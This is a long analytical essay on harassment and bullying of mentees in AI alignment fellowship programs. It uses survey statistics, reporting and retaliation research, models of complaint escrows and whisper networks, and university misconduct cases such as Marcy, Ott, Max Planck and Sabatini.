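The low figure for sexual harassment in the American sample also needs careful interpretation. Students ticked the categories on a list that they felt they had experienced, which is closer to asking whether they would call something sexual harassment than asking whether specific acts happened. The 5% also includes men, while the Texas figures cover only women. Given these differences, both surveys could accurately describe the same campus.

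Nature describes its respondents as self-selecting, so its results have the same weakness as the fieldwork survey's, though a general questionnaire about doctoral life should attract fewer people who respond specifically to report harassment. The Dutch survey covered people who had finished their doctorates, so it missed students who quit because of a supervisor.

Few of these numbers are specifically about supervisors. Nature reports that in around four in ten bullying cases, a student named the supervisor. If that worldwide share also holds in the United States, then about 7% of the American respondents (0.17 × 0.4) had a supervisor who bullied them. In an earlier Nature survey, which Inside Higher Ed covered, 21% of students reported bullying and 48% of those named their supervisor, which makes 10% of all respondents. The fall from 10% to 7% may not reflect a real change, because the surveys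 had different volunteers and the 7% figure covers only the United States.

Figures for bullying would miss some harmful pressure. In the Wellcome survey, 23% of junior researchers and students had felt pressured by their supervisor to produce a particular result. A student under this pressure may like her supervisor and report no harassment.

These rates can't be applied directly to a fellowship, because a doctorate lasts years and a fellowship lasts months. Suppose the 17% who reported bullying in the American sample had been exposed for three years on average, at a constant risk. At that risk, a little over 1% of fellows would report bullying over twelve weeks, about 4% if they also did a six-month extension, and about 7% with a twelve-month extension. Assuming a constant risk is crude, because bullying takes time to develop, which would lower the figure for a short program. But twelve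 weeks of work towards a single endorsement may be more intense than an ordinary term, which could raise it.

### Why satisfaction scores say little

No alignment program appears to have published a survey that asks fellows about mistreatment. Programs do publish satisfaction scores, which are usually high. The 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and their likelihood of recommending the program 9.2.

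These good scores make it unlikely that most mentors treated fellows badly, but they don't rule out that a few did. Three of the 63 could have given their mentors 1 out of 10, and the cohort's published average would still have been 8.1 if the other sixty averaged about 8.5.

A fellow who was mistreated may not give the program a low score. She may value the housing, the friends and the research, and base her score on those. She may also doubt that the feedback form is anonymous, or have left before anyone handed it out.

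The Nature survey shows that students can be satisfied with their PhD even if they have been mistreated. Of the American doctoral students, 78% were at least moderately satisfied, and 51% had experienced discrimination or harassment. These add up to 129%, so at least 29% of the students must be in both groups. Satisfaction also depends on how much time students get with their supervisor. Worldwide, about 82% of students who saw their supervisor for an hour or more a week were satisfied, compared with 69% of those who had less time. A mentor who gives his students plenty of time could therefore get high ratings from most of his group while humiliating one member.

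Programs could make their existing surveys more useful by publishing how many fellows gave each score. An average of 8.1 with three scores of 1 would at least prompt someone to ask what had happened.

### What no complaints would mean

A program might point out instead that nobody has complained. Suppose that a cohort has 120 fellows, that 5% of them experience mistreatment, and that each of those six has a one in ten chance of reporting it. Each stays silent with probability 0.9, so if they decide independently, the chance that the program receives no report at all is

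0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

So more often than not, the staff of this program would finish the year believing that nothing had gone wrong, even though six people had been harmed.

A year without complaints is some evidence that a program has no mistreatment, because such a program would never receive any (leaving aside mistaken complaints). An observer who initially considered the two programs equally likely would, after one year without complaints, put the chance of being in the bad one at about 35%. Five cohorts in a row without complaints would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that happening in the bad program is only about 4%.

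This chance depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate. In the fieldwork survey, 78 of the 417 respondents who had experienced harassing remarks reported them, or about 19%. At that rate, the chance of hearing nothing from six people falls to about 29%. At a 50% reporting rate, it would be under 2%.

The weakest assumption is that fellows decide independently whether to report. Fellows in one cohort often share their reasons for silence: perhaps none of them knows whom to tell, or all six had the same famous mentor. Suppose that in half of all cohorts nobody reports because nobody trusts the complaints procedure, and in the other half one in five reports. The average is still one in ten, but the chance of a year with no reports rises to about 63%. If the distrust lasts from one year to the next, five cohorts without a report are very little evidence about how common mistreatment is.

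By the same arithmetic, a program that improves its reporting procedures can look worse. If the reporting rate rose from one in ten to one in two, the expected number of complaints would go from 0.6 to 3 a year even if mentors behaved no differently. Something like this may have happened at Durham University in England. After it made sexual assault easier to report, it spent several years at or near the top of British universities for reported assaults.

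### Is the EA community worse than comparable groups?

The Durham example comes from *EA sexual harassment*, a 2026 EA Forum post whose author doubted that the movement has an unusual problem. The post appeared a few months after Lorenz described her treatment at CEA and is the most detailed attempt at a comparison so far.

The author started from the roughly 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's Community Health team handled in 2021, and judged that three to six of them clearly involved sexual misconduct. Estimates of the effective altruism (EA) community's size ranged from 4,700 to 10,000 people, which gives an annual rate between 0.03% and 0.13%. Harvard, Stanford and MIT publish the number of cases that reach their offices responsible for Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education. The author found annual rates at these universities of about 0.6% to 2% for disclosures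 and 0.09% to 0.17% for formal investigations. Counting all 19 EA cases would raise the EA rate to at most 0.4%.

But these rates count only reported cases. If 4% of one community's members experience harassment and 5% of them report it, the official rate is 0.2%. If 1% of another's do and 60% report it, the official rate is 0.6%, three times as high even though harassment is a quarter as common. One critic of the post compared it to charting poverty across countries that draw the poverty line in different places. Another argued that errors in both the number of cases and the size of the community were likely to make EA look better than it is. For instance, students live on campus for most of the year, while many people counted as members of EA may seldom meet another member in person.

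Reports can fall far short of the number of incidents. One woman replied that she had received unwanted flirtation at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences she had attended, but could recall none at about twenty other professional conferences. She had reported none of it, partly because the community was both social and professional and she could not tell what the rules were. She thought things had improved in recent years. Another woman, who worked in Washington, DC, had found other workplaces far worse and said that EA organisers had responded better than she would have expected from anyone in industry. She suspected that EA's visible resources for reporting harassment made outsiders overestimate the problem.

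The only direct comparison in the discussion came from a survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. Among women, 18% of those who identified with EA reported sexual harassment at work at some point in their lives, compared with 20% of other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. The person who presented these results doubted that they supported any conclusion. Blog readers who fill in surveys are an unusual group, and the lifetime figures include harassment from before someone had heard of EA.

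The post's author listed three explanations that fit the evidence: EA treats women badly and suppresses reports, it is about average, or it is better than average and more open about its failures. CEA's Community Health team held about 40 interviews and analysed survey data for a project on gender in 2023, which might have helped to choose between these explanations, but the author could find no published results. An answer about EA as a whole might not be much use for alignment anyway. One commenter suggested that mistreatment could be much more common than the EA average in AI circles or the Bay Area, and less common in other parts of the movement.

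Many replies questioned whether the comparison mattered. pete, a forum user, distinguished the claim that EA does worse than other communities from the claim that it falls short of its own standards. Her experiences in male-dominated EA settings had been much better than in other male-dominated settings, but she still criticised CEA's leaders for their handling of Lorenz's case because she thought the community could do better than a leading university. An event organiser made a similar point with invented numbers. If 10% of people at most events experienced harassment, she would want to know if the figure at hers was 40% or 0.2%. If it was 8%, she would work on making the event safer rather than announce that it was no worse than average.

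The author replied that comparing EA with universities would show how hard the problem is to fix. If universities do much better, EA can copy them, and if they do no better, further progress may be difficult and costly. That is a fair reason to collect the data. Another commenter noted that the data would also help a woman choosing between a job in EA and one elsewhere, since a warning to avoid EA would harm her if the alternative were more dangerous. But a program does not need to know how it ranks before it fixes a procedure that has failed someone. CEA left Lorenz's case alone for nine months, which would have been a mistake even if its rate of harassment had been the lowest in the world.

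### The call for incident reports

Lorenz and two colleagues are collecting accounts directly from people in AI safety. One colleague runs events at Coefficient Giving, and the other is a doctoral student in biosecurity at Berkeley. They published their call for accounts on 25 October 2026. The project is unfunded and independent of their employers.

Anyone who has experienced sexual harassment, workplace harassment or discrimination can fill in a form and then speak to one of the three for about half an hour. The organisers accept first-hand accounts, and second-hand ones if the person witnessed the incident or has evidence of it. Contributors must identify themselves to the person they speak to, which should keep out invented reports from strangers, but they can ask that person not to tell the other two who they are. Lorenz and her colleagues promise to share nothing without permission,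 except to warn someone of an imminent threat, and contributors may change their minds later. Accounts that people had already given them privately are included only if those people ask.

The organisers want to use the accounts to persuade funders, including Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and SFF, to require minimum standards from the organisations they support. The organisers also plan a list of recommendations and an open letter. They had published no results by early December.

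The project can show what kinds of mistreatment happen, and whether several people describe the same failure at the same organisation. A dozen detailed accounts of complaints that led to no action would be a strong argument for better procedures, however many people had no complaint. The project cannot show how common mistreatment is, because people choose whether to come forward, nobody knows how many saw the call, and the organisers openly believe the field has a problem. One of them writes that she sees harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week. The organisers will know who each contributor is, but that does not establish what happened, and the call does not mention asking the accused person or organisation for a reply. A small number of accounts would be just as hard to interpret, because some people may not want to describe an incident to an employee of the field's largest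 funder, even one acting in a private capacity.

Estimating how common mistreatment is would require a survey of everyone a program had admitted, including those who left early. The survey would have to list specific acts of bullying and exploitation as well as sexual harassment, cover a fixed period, and ask whether the person responsible was a mentor, a member of staff or another fellow. One cohort is too small for a precise estimate. If six of 120 fellows (5%) reported mistreatment, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 2% to 11%. If 5% of all 631 researchers MATS has trained reported it, the range would narrow to roughly 3.5% to 7%. Pooling cohorts or programs would also make it harder to trace answers to individuals, particularly if an outside body held the data.

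## Why do so few mentees report?

A reporting rate of one in ten is similar to what researchers find in ordinary workplaces. In 2016 the EEOC, the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, reviewed studies of harassment and found that 6% to 13% of the people affected had filed a formal complaint. The rate was only 2% in a study of university staff and students, but 17% to 20% in a study of Latina women at several companies. About 30% of those affected had spoken to a supervisor, manager or union representative, and 50% to 70% had sought support from friends or other people they trusted. If mentees behave similarly, a fellow's housemates will often know about her mentor's behaviour when the program does not.

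Some people stay silent because the incident was minor. In one study of law enforcement, women almost never reported gender harassment, but they formally reported unwanted touching 8% of the time and sexual coercion 30% of the time. Even so, about 70% of the women who experienced coercion did not formally report it.

HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that 99.8% of people who experience sexual harassment at work never file a complaint. The underlying study, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, counted charges filed with government agencies, so the 99.8% includes people who complained only to their employer.

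Research trainees may complain more often than other workers. Moss and Mahmoudi (2021, *STEM the bullying*) surveyed 2,006 people, recruited largely through advertisements in Science and Nature and through the American Chemical Society. Of those who said that an academic superior had bullied them, 41% were graduate students at the time and 28% were postdoctoral researchers. About 29% had reported it. Most of the others had avoided the bully or relied on friends and family, and 61% gave fear of retaliation as a reason for not reporting. But 84% of all respondents said they had been bullied, compared with 25% to 33% in typical academic surveys, so the advertisements clearly attracted people who wanted to describe being bullied. Such people are probably also more likely to have complained, which would make 29% an overestimate.

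### What happens to people who speak up

The EEOC reports that 75% of employees who spoke out against mistreatment faced some form of retaliation. The figure comes from Cortina and Magley's *Raising Voice, Risking Retaliation* (2003), which used a survey of federal court employees in one region of the US. According to *Researching Rudeness*, by Cortina, Kabat-Farr and colleagues, the survey began when a task force of judges, lawyers and court staff hired psychologists to study gender bias. The psychologists sent all 1,167 employees a questionnaire about rude, condescending or excluding behaviour by superiors and colleagues over the previous five years. They had wanted to ask about only the previous one or two years, but the task force feared that this would turn up too little.

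PLANSPONSOR's *Bad Manners in the Workplace Hurt Productivity*, a short trade article apparently about the same survey, gives more detail. About 71% of employees had experienced such behaviour. A quarter of these had confronted the person, told a superior or complained to co-workers, and two-thirds of those who did so had faced retaliation, including worse duties, missed promotions and being shunned by colleagues. It is unclear why the article gives two-thirds and the EEOC 75%. Either way, the estimate is based on only about 200 people (0.71 × 0.25 × 1,167 ≈ 207).

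The survey's main strength is that the psychologists approached a whole workforce, not just people who had already complained. But "speaking out" included grumbling to a colleague, and "retaliation" included being treated coldly, so the study does not show that 75% of formal complainants lose something important. The employees also had to judge why they were treated badly afterwards. A supervisor who is rude in March and refuses a promotion in June may have intended to refuse it anyway.

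Later studies have found similar rates of retaliation among people who sought outside help. *Time's Up study says many who report harassment face retaliation* (Noveck, 2020) covers an analysis of about 3,300 requests for legal assistance. More than seven in ten of those who had reported harassment described retaliation. In the Massachusetts study, 68% of charges also alleged retaliation. Both figures probably overstate the risk, because an employee whose complaint went well has little reason to look for a lawyer. Even so, according to UMass Amherst, only 12% of the Massachusetts charges led managers to agree to change workplace practices.

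Academics who complain are often unhappy with the result too. In Moss and Mahmoudi's survey, 58% of those who had reported bullying called the outcome unfair and biased. *Empowering bystanders*, a January 2026 paper on academic bullying, cites survey data in which two-thirds of targets tried to do something and were dissatisfied with what followed. It warns that a junior researcher who reports a celebrated scientist may lose a contract renewal or a letter of recommendation, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

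The psychologist Mindy Bergman told the EEOC that helpful and hurtful responses to reports were about equally common. Because even a helpful response did not undo the damage, she considered reporting a bad gamble for the individual's well-being. In *Written Testimony of Lilia Cortina* (2016), Cortina agreed that silence is the most reasonable response in many organisations. According to infoDOCKET's *National Academies of Science Releases Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), the National Academies judged that women who feared retaliation assessed the risk accurately. But silence is harmful too, and the court employees who said nothing showed symptoms of anxiety and depression.

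### What might keep a fellow quiet

Nobody appears to have asked alignment fellows why they did not report misconduct, so explanations rely on how programs work and on what people in similar positions have told researchers.

The fear of a bad reference is well documented in universities. In Moss and Mahmoudi's survey, 48% of those who had been bullied said the bully had given them a bad or unfair recommendation. Some were presumably guessing, since people seldom see their own references, and the survey's definition of bullying already mentioned false recommendations. It is fairly safe to infer that this fear also silences alignment fellows, because employers in the field rely heavily on mentors' opinions. A fellow may never find out what her mentor said about her, so even a fair mentor cannot easily reassure her.

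A mentee might plan to report her mentor once she no longer needs him. *Institutional-level drivers of gender-inequitable scientific career progression in sub-Saharan Africa*, which drew on interviews with researchers in fellowship programs, found that most of the women who had experienced sexual harassment did not want to discuss it while still enrolled. One said she might talk "after I am done and out of this place". But an alignment fellow may still need her mentor's goodwill years after the program, so she may never feel safe reporting him.

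The African study also found that women were confused about where to complain. Most of the affected women knew of no harassment policy at their institution and had never received an induction or handbook that mentioned one. They said neither the institution nor the consortium above it had clear procedures. A fellow whose mentor works for an AI company is in a similar position, because the program and the company may each assume the other is responsible. No public case shows this happening in an alignment program, though a similar division between CEA's HR staff and its Community Health team may have contributed to the nine months without action in Lorenz's case.

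In a stream of three fellows, any detail about a meeting or a draft could reveal who wrote an anonymous complaint. If only one of the three is a woman, a complaint about remarks to women could also identify her. *Changing the face of academic medicine*, a plan for medical institutions, warns that the usual reporting routes may not protect someone who is the only person of their background in an area. It adds that retaliation can look like an honest change in someone's duties. For instance, a mentor could give the most promising experiment to another fellow and would probably have a respectable scientific reason.

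There are documented cases in EA of complaint handlers being friends with the people they investigate, but no documentation of how this affects reporting. The woman who complained about Cotton-Barratt did so knowing that Wise was his friend, but anyone who decided against complaining for that reason would not appear in an investigation.

Visa threats have also been reported in universities. About 9% of the bullied respondents in Moss and Mahmoudi's survey said their superior had cancelled their visa or threatened to. Apparently about 40% of the whole sample were working outside their own country, so the rate among people with a visa to lose may be above 20%. A MATS mentor has less direct power, because the program arranges visas and housing. But a fellow who left the program could lose both her room and her right to stay in the country. If she fears that a complaint would end with her leaving,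 she could keep quiet even if her mentor has never threatened her.

A mentee may also wonder whether what happened counts as misconduct. A Washington Courts survey of state court employees found that many did not recognise certain behaviour as harassment even when they found it offensive. This doubt is a poor guide to how serious the behaviour was. The EEOC cites research in three organisations that found women suffered similar psychological, health and work problems whether or not they considered their experience sexual harassment. This is an inference, but bullying may be especially hard to recognise in alignment research, where newcomers expect blunt criticism and may mistake contempt for high standards.

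Some mentees believe that advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe and that few people know how to prevent it. A mentee who thinks her mentor is one of those few may worry that a complaint would hinder that work as well as harm his career. One woman told Bloomberg that others had used a similar argument against allegations like hers, but no survey seems to have measured how common the worry is.

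The worry that a complaint will reduce the mentor's research is also weaker than it may seem, even for someone who shares his view of the danger. It leaves out the research that mentees won't do if he drives them out of the field, and a mentor who takes two fellows a year for ten years affects twenty careers. Losing his fellows also wouldn't stop him from working, and he might even get more done without them.

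### Waiting for someone else to report

Suppose a mentor has mistreated two fellows in different cohorts, and neither knows about the other. A fellow who reports him alone has a 20% chance of success, because it is her word against his. If both report, their accounts support each other and the chance rises to 70%. Success is worth 10 to each of them, in arbitrary units. Reporting costs 4, in time, stress and lost goodwill, whether or not it succeeds. Silence counts as zero. The expected value of reporting is then

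alone: 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2

together: 0.7 × 10 − 4 = +3.

The two fellows face what economists call a coordination problem. Both would be better off if they both reported, but if each expects the other to stay silent, each will reasonably stay silent too.

To see how confident a fellow would need to be, let *q* be the chance that someone else also reports. Reporting is worthwhile if

3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 0,

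which means that *q* has to be above 40%. The fellow does not even know whether the mentor has mistreated anyone else. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he has, she needs to be more than 80% sure that this other person would come forward.

The numbers are invented, but they help to compare possible remedies. If the program protected her work and her endorsement well enough to reduce the harm from reporting from 4 to 1, a lone report would have an expected value of +1, and she would not need anyone else to join her. If the harm stayed at 4, a lone report would still be worthwhile if its chance of success rose above 40%. If she also valued protecting later fellows at another 10, a lone report would have an expected value of zero, since 0.2 × 20 − 4 = 0. This may be why some people report even when they expect it to go badly for them.

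Two people rarely report at the same time. If the first complaint becomes known, a second person can join at much lower risk, but the first has to report without knowing whether anyone else will.

### Information escrows

In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ayres and Unkovic called the risk of being the first to complain the first-mover disadvantage. They proposed that people give written complaints to a trusted intermediary, who forwards a complaint only if someone else submits one about the same person. Until then, neither the accused nor the authorities learn that the complaint exists.

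In the model above, a deposited complaint is worth +3 if it is matched and nothing if it is not. If writing it lowers the fellow's payoff by 0.2, she gains by depositing it whenever the chance of a match is above about 7% (0.2 ÷ 3), compared with the 40% she needed for an open report. Matched complaints may also be more convincing than complaints from two people who come forward together, because each person wrote her account before she knew about the other.

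The best-known escrow is Callisto, which an American non-profit introduced on college campuses in 2015. A student could save a dated record of an assault, send it to the college immediately, or have it sent only if another student named the same person. *Callisto* (2018), by Rajan, Qin and colleagues, describes a later version that encrypts each entry so that nobody at Callisto can read it before a match. After a match, a lawyer contacts each user separately and explains her options, and she can still decide not to report.

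Callisto has said that students who visited its campus site were about five times as likely to report an assault as other victims. This is weak evidence that escrows increase reporting, because students who look for a reporting site are often already thinking about reporting. There seems to be no published trial comparing similar campuses with and without an escrow. Callisto has also said that roughly 15% of students who used its matching feature found a match. This suggests that most people who deposit a complaint won't get a match, though 15% would still be enough to make depositing worthwhile in the model.

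An escrow does nothing about a mentor with only one victim. It could even make things worse if a fellow deposits her complaint and waits when she would otherwise have reported him openly. If no second complaint arrives, she may conclude that she misjudged him, even though he may have mistreated only her, or his other victims may never have used the system. An escrow should at least remind people regularly that they can still report directly.

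Low use is a serious problem in a small field. Suppose a mentor has mistreated one other fellow, and each victim has a 10% chance of using the escrow. The first fellow's complaint then has a 10% chance of finding a match. With three other victims, the chance is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%,

and if half of all victims used the escrow, it would be about 88%. MATS has only slightly more fellows than mentors, so a typical mentor there may need several years to supervise even four people. An alignment escrow would therefore have to keep complaints for years and cover several programs, since the same researcher may mentor at more than one.

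Even if the escrow works as intended, a mentor who has supervised only four people can probably guess which two complained. A fellow may also doubt that her complaint will stay secret until it is matched. If she thinks an unmatched complaint has a one in five chance of leaking and becoming, in effect, a lone report, she needs the chance of a match to be about 18%, more than the rate Callisto reported. An outside lawyer would probably seem safer to her than program staff who have lunch with her mentor.

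Someone who receives confidential complaints can become an informal escrow, as Wise did in Cotton-Barratt's case, but has no rule about when to act. The advantage of a formal escrow is that people agree on the condition for acting before they know whom the complaints are about.

### Whisper networks

Many people warn one another privately without involving any organisation. In September 2026 the New York Post reported that women in Silicon Valley were sharing a private spreadsheet of more than 100 men accused of sexual misconduct, including rape. The list reportedly includes well-known investors and, according to Shrivastav's *Silicon Valley’s Secret ‘Whisper Network’*, people associated with major AI companies. Tech Times UK's *Female Tech Workers Warn Each Other With Secret Silicon Valley* (2026) notes that the Post could not verify the individual accounts. Both articles repeat the Post's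 reporting without independently confirming it, and neither connects the list to an alignment program.

A young woman in the industry told the Post that she had found the network only because she "started asking around". The women who ran it then invited her to add her own account, as Landymore (2026) also reported in *Private List Warns Woman of "Over a Hundred" Allegedly Predatory Men*. Another woman feared that if she sought justice and lost, she would be "blacklisted from every investor in town", a risk that a private warning largely avoids.

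Unlike an escrow, such a network can warn people the same evening and on the basis of a single account, so it can protect others from a mentor who has had only one victim. It may also help victims find each other. A fellow who learns that someone else has had the same experience with her mentor can ask whether that person would report too, and this may bring her above the 40% threshold. But if the two talk before writing anything down, the mentor can later argue that one influenced the other.

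The people who most need a warning about a mentor are often the least likely to get one. A fellow who arrives from abroad in June does not know whom to ask, and a SPAR mentee on another continent may not know there is anything to ask. If well-connected fellows hear the warnings and quietly choose other streams, the mentor's remaining mentees may be mainly newcomers who have heard nothing.

Private lists are also unfair to people who are wrongly listed. A man who does not know he is on a list cannot reply, point out a case of mistaken identity, or ask for a malicious entry to be removed. He may lose collaborators without learning why. Readers may also find it hard to tell how much evidence there is, because five people may repeat a warning that started with one person. The same list may include men accused of clumsy flirting and men accused of rape.

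How much evidence a warning about a mentor needs depends on what someone does with it. A fellow who hears one from a trusted friend can reasonably rank another mentor first, even if she is unsure it is true. If the warning is wrong, the mentor loses one applicant out of many. But a program that removed him on the same evidence could seriously damage an innocent person's career. The program should instead ask the friend to tell the person with first-hand knowledge how to report, without pressing the friend for that person's name.

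## What did universities and funders learn from their own cases?

Scientists also had whisper networks, and from 2015 journalists made some of the warnings public. The universities involved had far more authority over the accused scientists than an alignment program has over a mentor. They paid the scientists' salaries, could suspend them, and had legal duties towards their students. Several universities still acted late or didn't disclose what they had found. Some of their difficulties came from tenure, which mentors in a twelve-week fellowship don't have, but others could arise in any small field with a few famous people.

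### A warning that students never heard about

In June 2015, after a six-month investigation, the University of California, Berkeley concluded that Geoffrey Marcy, an astronomer there and a pioneer in the search for planets around other stars, had broken its rules against sexual harassment. The investigators' report covered four formal complaints dating back to April 2011 and incidents spanning more than ten years, according to Physics Today's *UC Berkeley releases report on Geoffrey Marcy sexual harassment investigation* (2015). Berkeley made no public announcement. It gave Marcy rules for his future behaviour and warned him that he could be suspended or dismissed if he broke them.

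*Famous Berkeley Astronomer Violated Sexual Harassment Policies Over Many Years* (Ghorayshi, 2015) made the finding public that October. Marcy apologised publicly but denied some of the investigators' conclusions. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2015), Berkeley told its critics that it had imposed real consequences, because Marcy had lost the procedural protections that other professors have. But nineteen senior astronomers at Berkeley, including the department's interim chair, wrote that he could not do the job of a faculty member, according to Physics World's *Berkeley astronomers question future of Geoffrey Marcy after harassment charge*. He resigned within a week of the first article, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Berkeley astronomer accused of sexually harassing students resigns* (2015). The US National Academy of Sciences expelled him in 2021.

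Berkeley's argument had some merit, because a tenured professor can fight dismissal for a long time and the agreement would have made it quicker to dismiss him. But it would only have helped after he had harassed someone else, and his students could not invoke an agreement they did not know about.

A program can stop inviting a mentor because he has no tenure there. But it can still repeat Berkeley's other mistake by warning him privately and then matching him with new fellows who don't know about the warning. More than four years passed between April 2011 and Berkeley's warning, long enough for a program with two cohorts a year to give such a mentor new fellows about eight times.

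### When the harm is an ordinary academic decision

Christian Ott, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), fell in love with a graduate student in his research group and then removed her from the group, according to BuzzFeed News' *He Fell In Love With His Grad Student*. She and another student complained. Caltech concluded in 2015 that he had harassed both of them because of their gender, and it rejected his appeal against the sanctions. Ott said he was not free to discuss most of the case, but he disputed having fired anyone. He wrote that when a student has problems, several faculty members get involved and find a solution that does not harm her.

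Caltech suspended him without pay, barred him from campus and arranged coaching to improve his mentoring. He had to show that he had changed before he could advise students again, according to Physics Today's *Caltech suspends astrophysics professor for gender-based harassment* (2016). Caltech later added a year to the suspension because he had contacted one of the students, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Caltech Professor Who Harassed Two Female Students Has Resigned*. The Los Angeles Times' *Caltech professor resigns after investigation finds he harassed female grad students* (2017) reported that he announced his resignation in August 2017, while a committee was still considering whether to reinstate him.

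A rule about dating would not have been enough to protect this student, because she lost her place in a research group, which a supervisor can take away without asking a student out.

This lesson also applies to fellowships, where a mentor can end a project with less formality than a professor needs to drop a doctoral student. Fellows need the safeguard Ott described at Caltech, whether or not it worked in his own group. They have no department, so program staff would have to provide it. Staff could require a mentor to explain why he wants to remove a fellow, and could find the fellow another supervisor before the removal.

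Caltech's timetable would be too slow for a fellowship. The university opened its investigation in June 2015 and suspended Ott in September, a gap about as long as a MATS program. A fellow in the students' position would need a new supervisor within days, while the facts were still in dispute. Coaching and a supervised return also make more sense for a professor with decades of employment ahead of him than for a mentor who volunteers for one summer.

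### Moving to an employer that may not know

Caltech announced its decision in January 2016 without naming Ott, but reporters identified him. Two years later, news emerged that the University of Turku in Finland was about to hire him. Another university had made him an offer shortly before, according to *Archive for Christian Ott*, a collection of posts on an astronomy blog. Turku dropped the appointment after other astronomers protested.

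Turku could have learned about the case from an internet search, but only because journalists had identified Ott. Otherwise, the university would have had to rely on what Ott and his referees chose to mention. A former employer has reasons to stay silent, including privacy rules and the risk of a lawsuit. If a professor resigns before an investigation ends, the employer may have no finding to pass on.

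People who speak up about a new appointment also take a risk. *Archive for Christian Ott* describes a later trial in Turku and quotes people who had faced what they called baseless charges. They said they could fight the case because they had money and the support of their scientific community, and that a PhD student might not have fared so well.

A law that Washington state passed in 2020 requires people applying for jobs at its universities and colleges to declare any substantiated findings of sexual misconduct against them. They must also say whether they are under investigation or left a job during an investigation, and permit past employers to disclose misconduct. That permission removes one reason for former employers to stay silent, and the questions about investigations cover professors who resign before investigators reach a finding.

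The problem is probably worse in fellowships. A mentor can leave one program and start mentoring at another without changing jobs, so nothing on his CV would prompt a question. Programs could copy the Washington form at almost no cost, but sharing information about mentors more widely raises harder questions of fairness.

### Bullying by people with few superiors

The Max Planck Society runs more than 80 research institutes in Germany, mostly with public money. Their directors have unusual freedom over budgets and hiring because the society traditionally chooses outstanding scientists and lets them build an institute around their work. In 2018, bullying cases against two directors became public.

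The German magazine Der Spiegel reported in February that an unnamed director had bullied graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In June, BuzzFeed identified her as Guinevere Kauffmann of the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics and added allegations of racist comments. Kauffmann then wrote to Nature to defend herself and explain the behaviour. The Max Planck Society said it had known of the accusations since January 2016, though it had earlier given the date as June 2016. It said that Kauffmann had been taking part in training since then and that there had been no further complaints. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Star Scientist From The Max Planck Society Allegedly Harassed And Bullied*, the institute and the society apparently did not change their complaint procedures for two years. The institute's leaders first discussed a new code of conduct in response to the Der Spiegel article,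 according to an internal memo from April 2018.

The other director was Tania Singer, a neuroscientist known for her research on empathy. A commission confirmed bullying allegations made by several members of her institute in Leipzig, and she agreed to step down that December. The society spoke of "significant failures in leadership", according to a Science article that C C (2018) excerpted on a web forum. BuzzFeed News' *She Is The World's Most Renowned Empathy Researcher* reported that 30 scientists from about half a dozen other institutes had by then contacted reporters with similar accusations against directors.

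The Max Planck Society's president conceded that the society should have dealt with the misconduct at its astrophysics institute more effectively, according to Physics World's *Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics hit by bullying allegations*. The society hired an outside law firm to receive reports. People could stay anonymous and decide whether the lawyers passed on what they had said.

It also surveyed its staff of over 20,000, and more than 9,000 took part. One in ten respondents said they had experienced bullying in the past 12 months, and one in five said they had over a longer period, according to Chemistry World's *Thousands of researchers asked about working culture following public reports of bullying*. More than half the staff did not answer, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The survey is still better evidence than most surveys of researchers, because the society approached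 its whole workforce.

Seven years after the first cases, Der Spiegel and the broadcaster DW interviewed more than 30 scientists about Max Planck institutes. More than half said they had experienced or witnessed misconduct by senior staff, often directors. Many had come from abroad. Science|Business' *Max Planck bullying scandal highlights vulnerability of young international researchers* (2025) quoted a representative of European doctoral candidates who said that people in academia start to get used to such treatment. The interviews cannot show whether bullying had become more or less common since 2018, but they suggest that a new place to report it had not been enough, which is unsurprising if directors kept the same control over their staff's careers.

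500 Women Scientists Fribourg-Bern's *An Open Letter to the Leadership of the Max Planck Society (MPG)* made a different criticism. It expressed concern about a series of publicised dismissals and demotions of female directors, and pointed to similar cases involving senior women at other European universities. Both directors in the 2018 cases were women, though most of the society's directors were men. This raises the possibility that the society tolerated the same behaviour from others, even if the complaints were true. An organisation can reduce this risk by setting penalties before it knows whom they will affect.

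A mentor has less power than a Max Planck director, who may control a researcher's contract and salary. But a program that needs famous mentors to attract applicants and donors has much the same reason to be patient with them as the Max Planck Society has with its directors. An outside lawyer is one remedy that mentoring programs could easily adopt, and several small programs could share one. Programs should also be careful about the claim that a mentor has had no further complaints since his training. If fellows had no reason to trust the complaints procedure before the training, they may not have complained afterwards either.

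### A policy finding and a jury's verdict

David Sabatini was a prominent cancer biologist at the Whitehead Institute, a research centre affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2021, a routine staff inquiry raised concerns about his laboratory, and Whitehead hired an outside law firm. According to a Chinese report, *美国科学家打贏性骚扰诽谤案，女方须赔偿600万美元* (张, 2026), the firm found that he had broken the institute's policies on consensual relationships and harassment, created a sexualised atmosphere in his laboratory, and tried to mislead the investigators and influence witnesses.

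Sabatini's relationship was with Kristin Knouse, a younger scientist. He had sat on her doctoral thesis committee, and she was a Whitehead fellow when the relationship began in 2018. Knouse said that he had coerced her. Sabatini said that they had both consented and that she accused him after he ended the relationship. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which employed him, dismissed him. He resigned from Whitehead, and later from MIT after three senior MIT officials recommended revoking his tenure.

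In October 2021, David Sabatini sued Knouse, the Whitehead Institute and its director, claiming that a "former lover" wanted revenge, according to Endpoints News' *Former MIT scientist David Sabatini fires back at accuser*. An appeals court let his claims against Knouse continue and revived those against the institute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-MIT Professor Accused of Harassment Can Bring Defamation Suit* (2025). His case against the institute and its director eventually failed.

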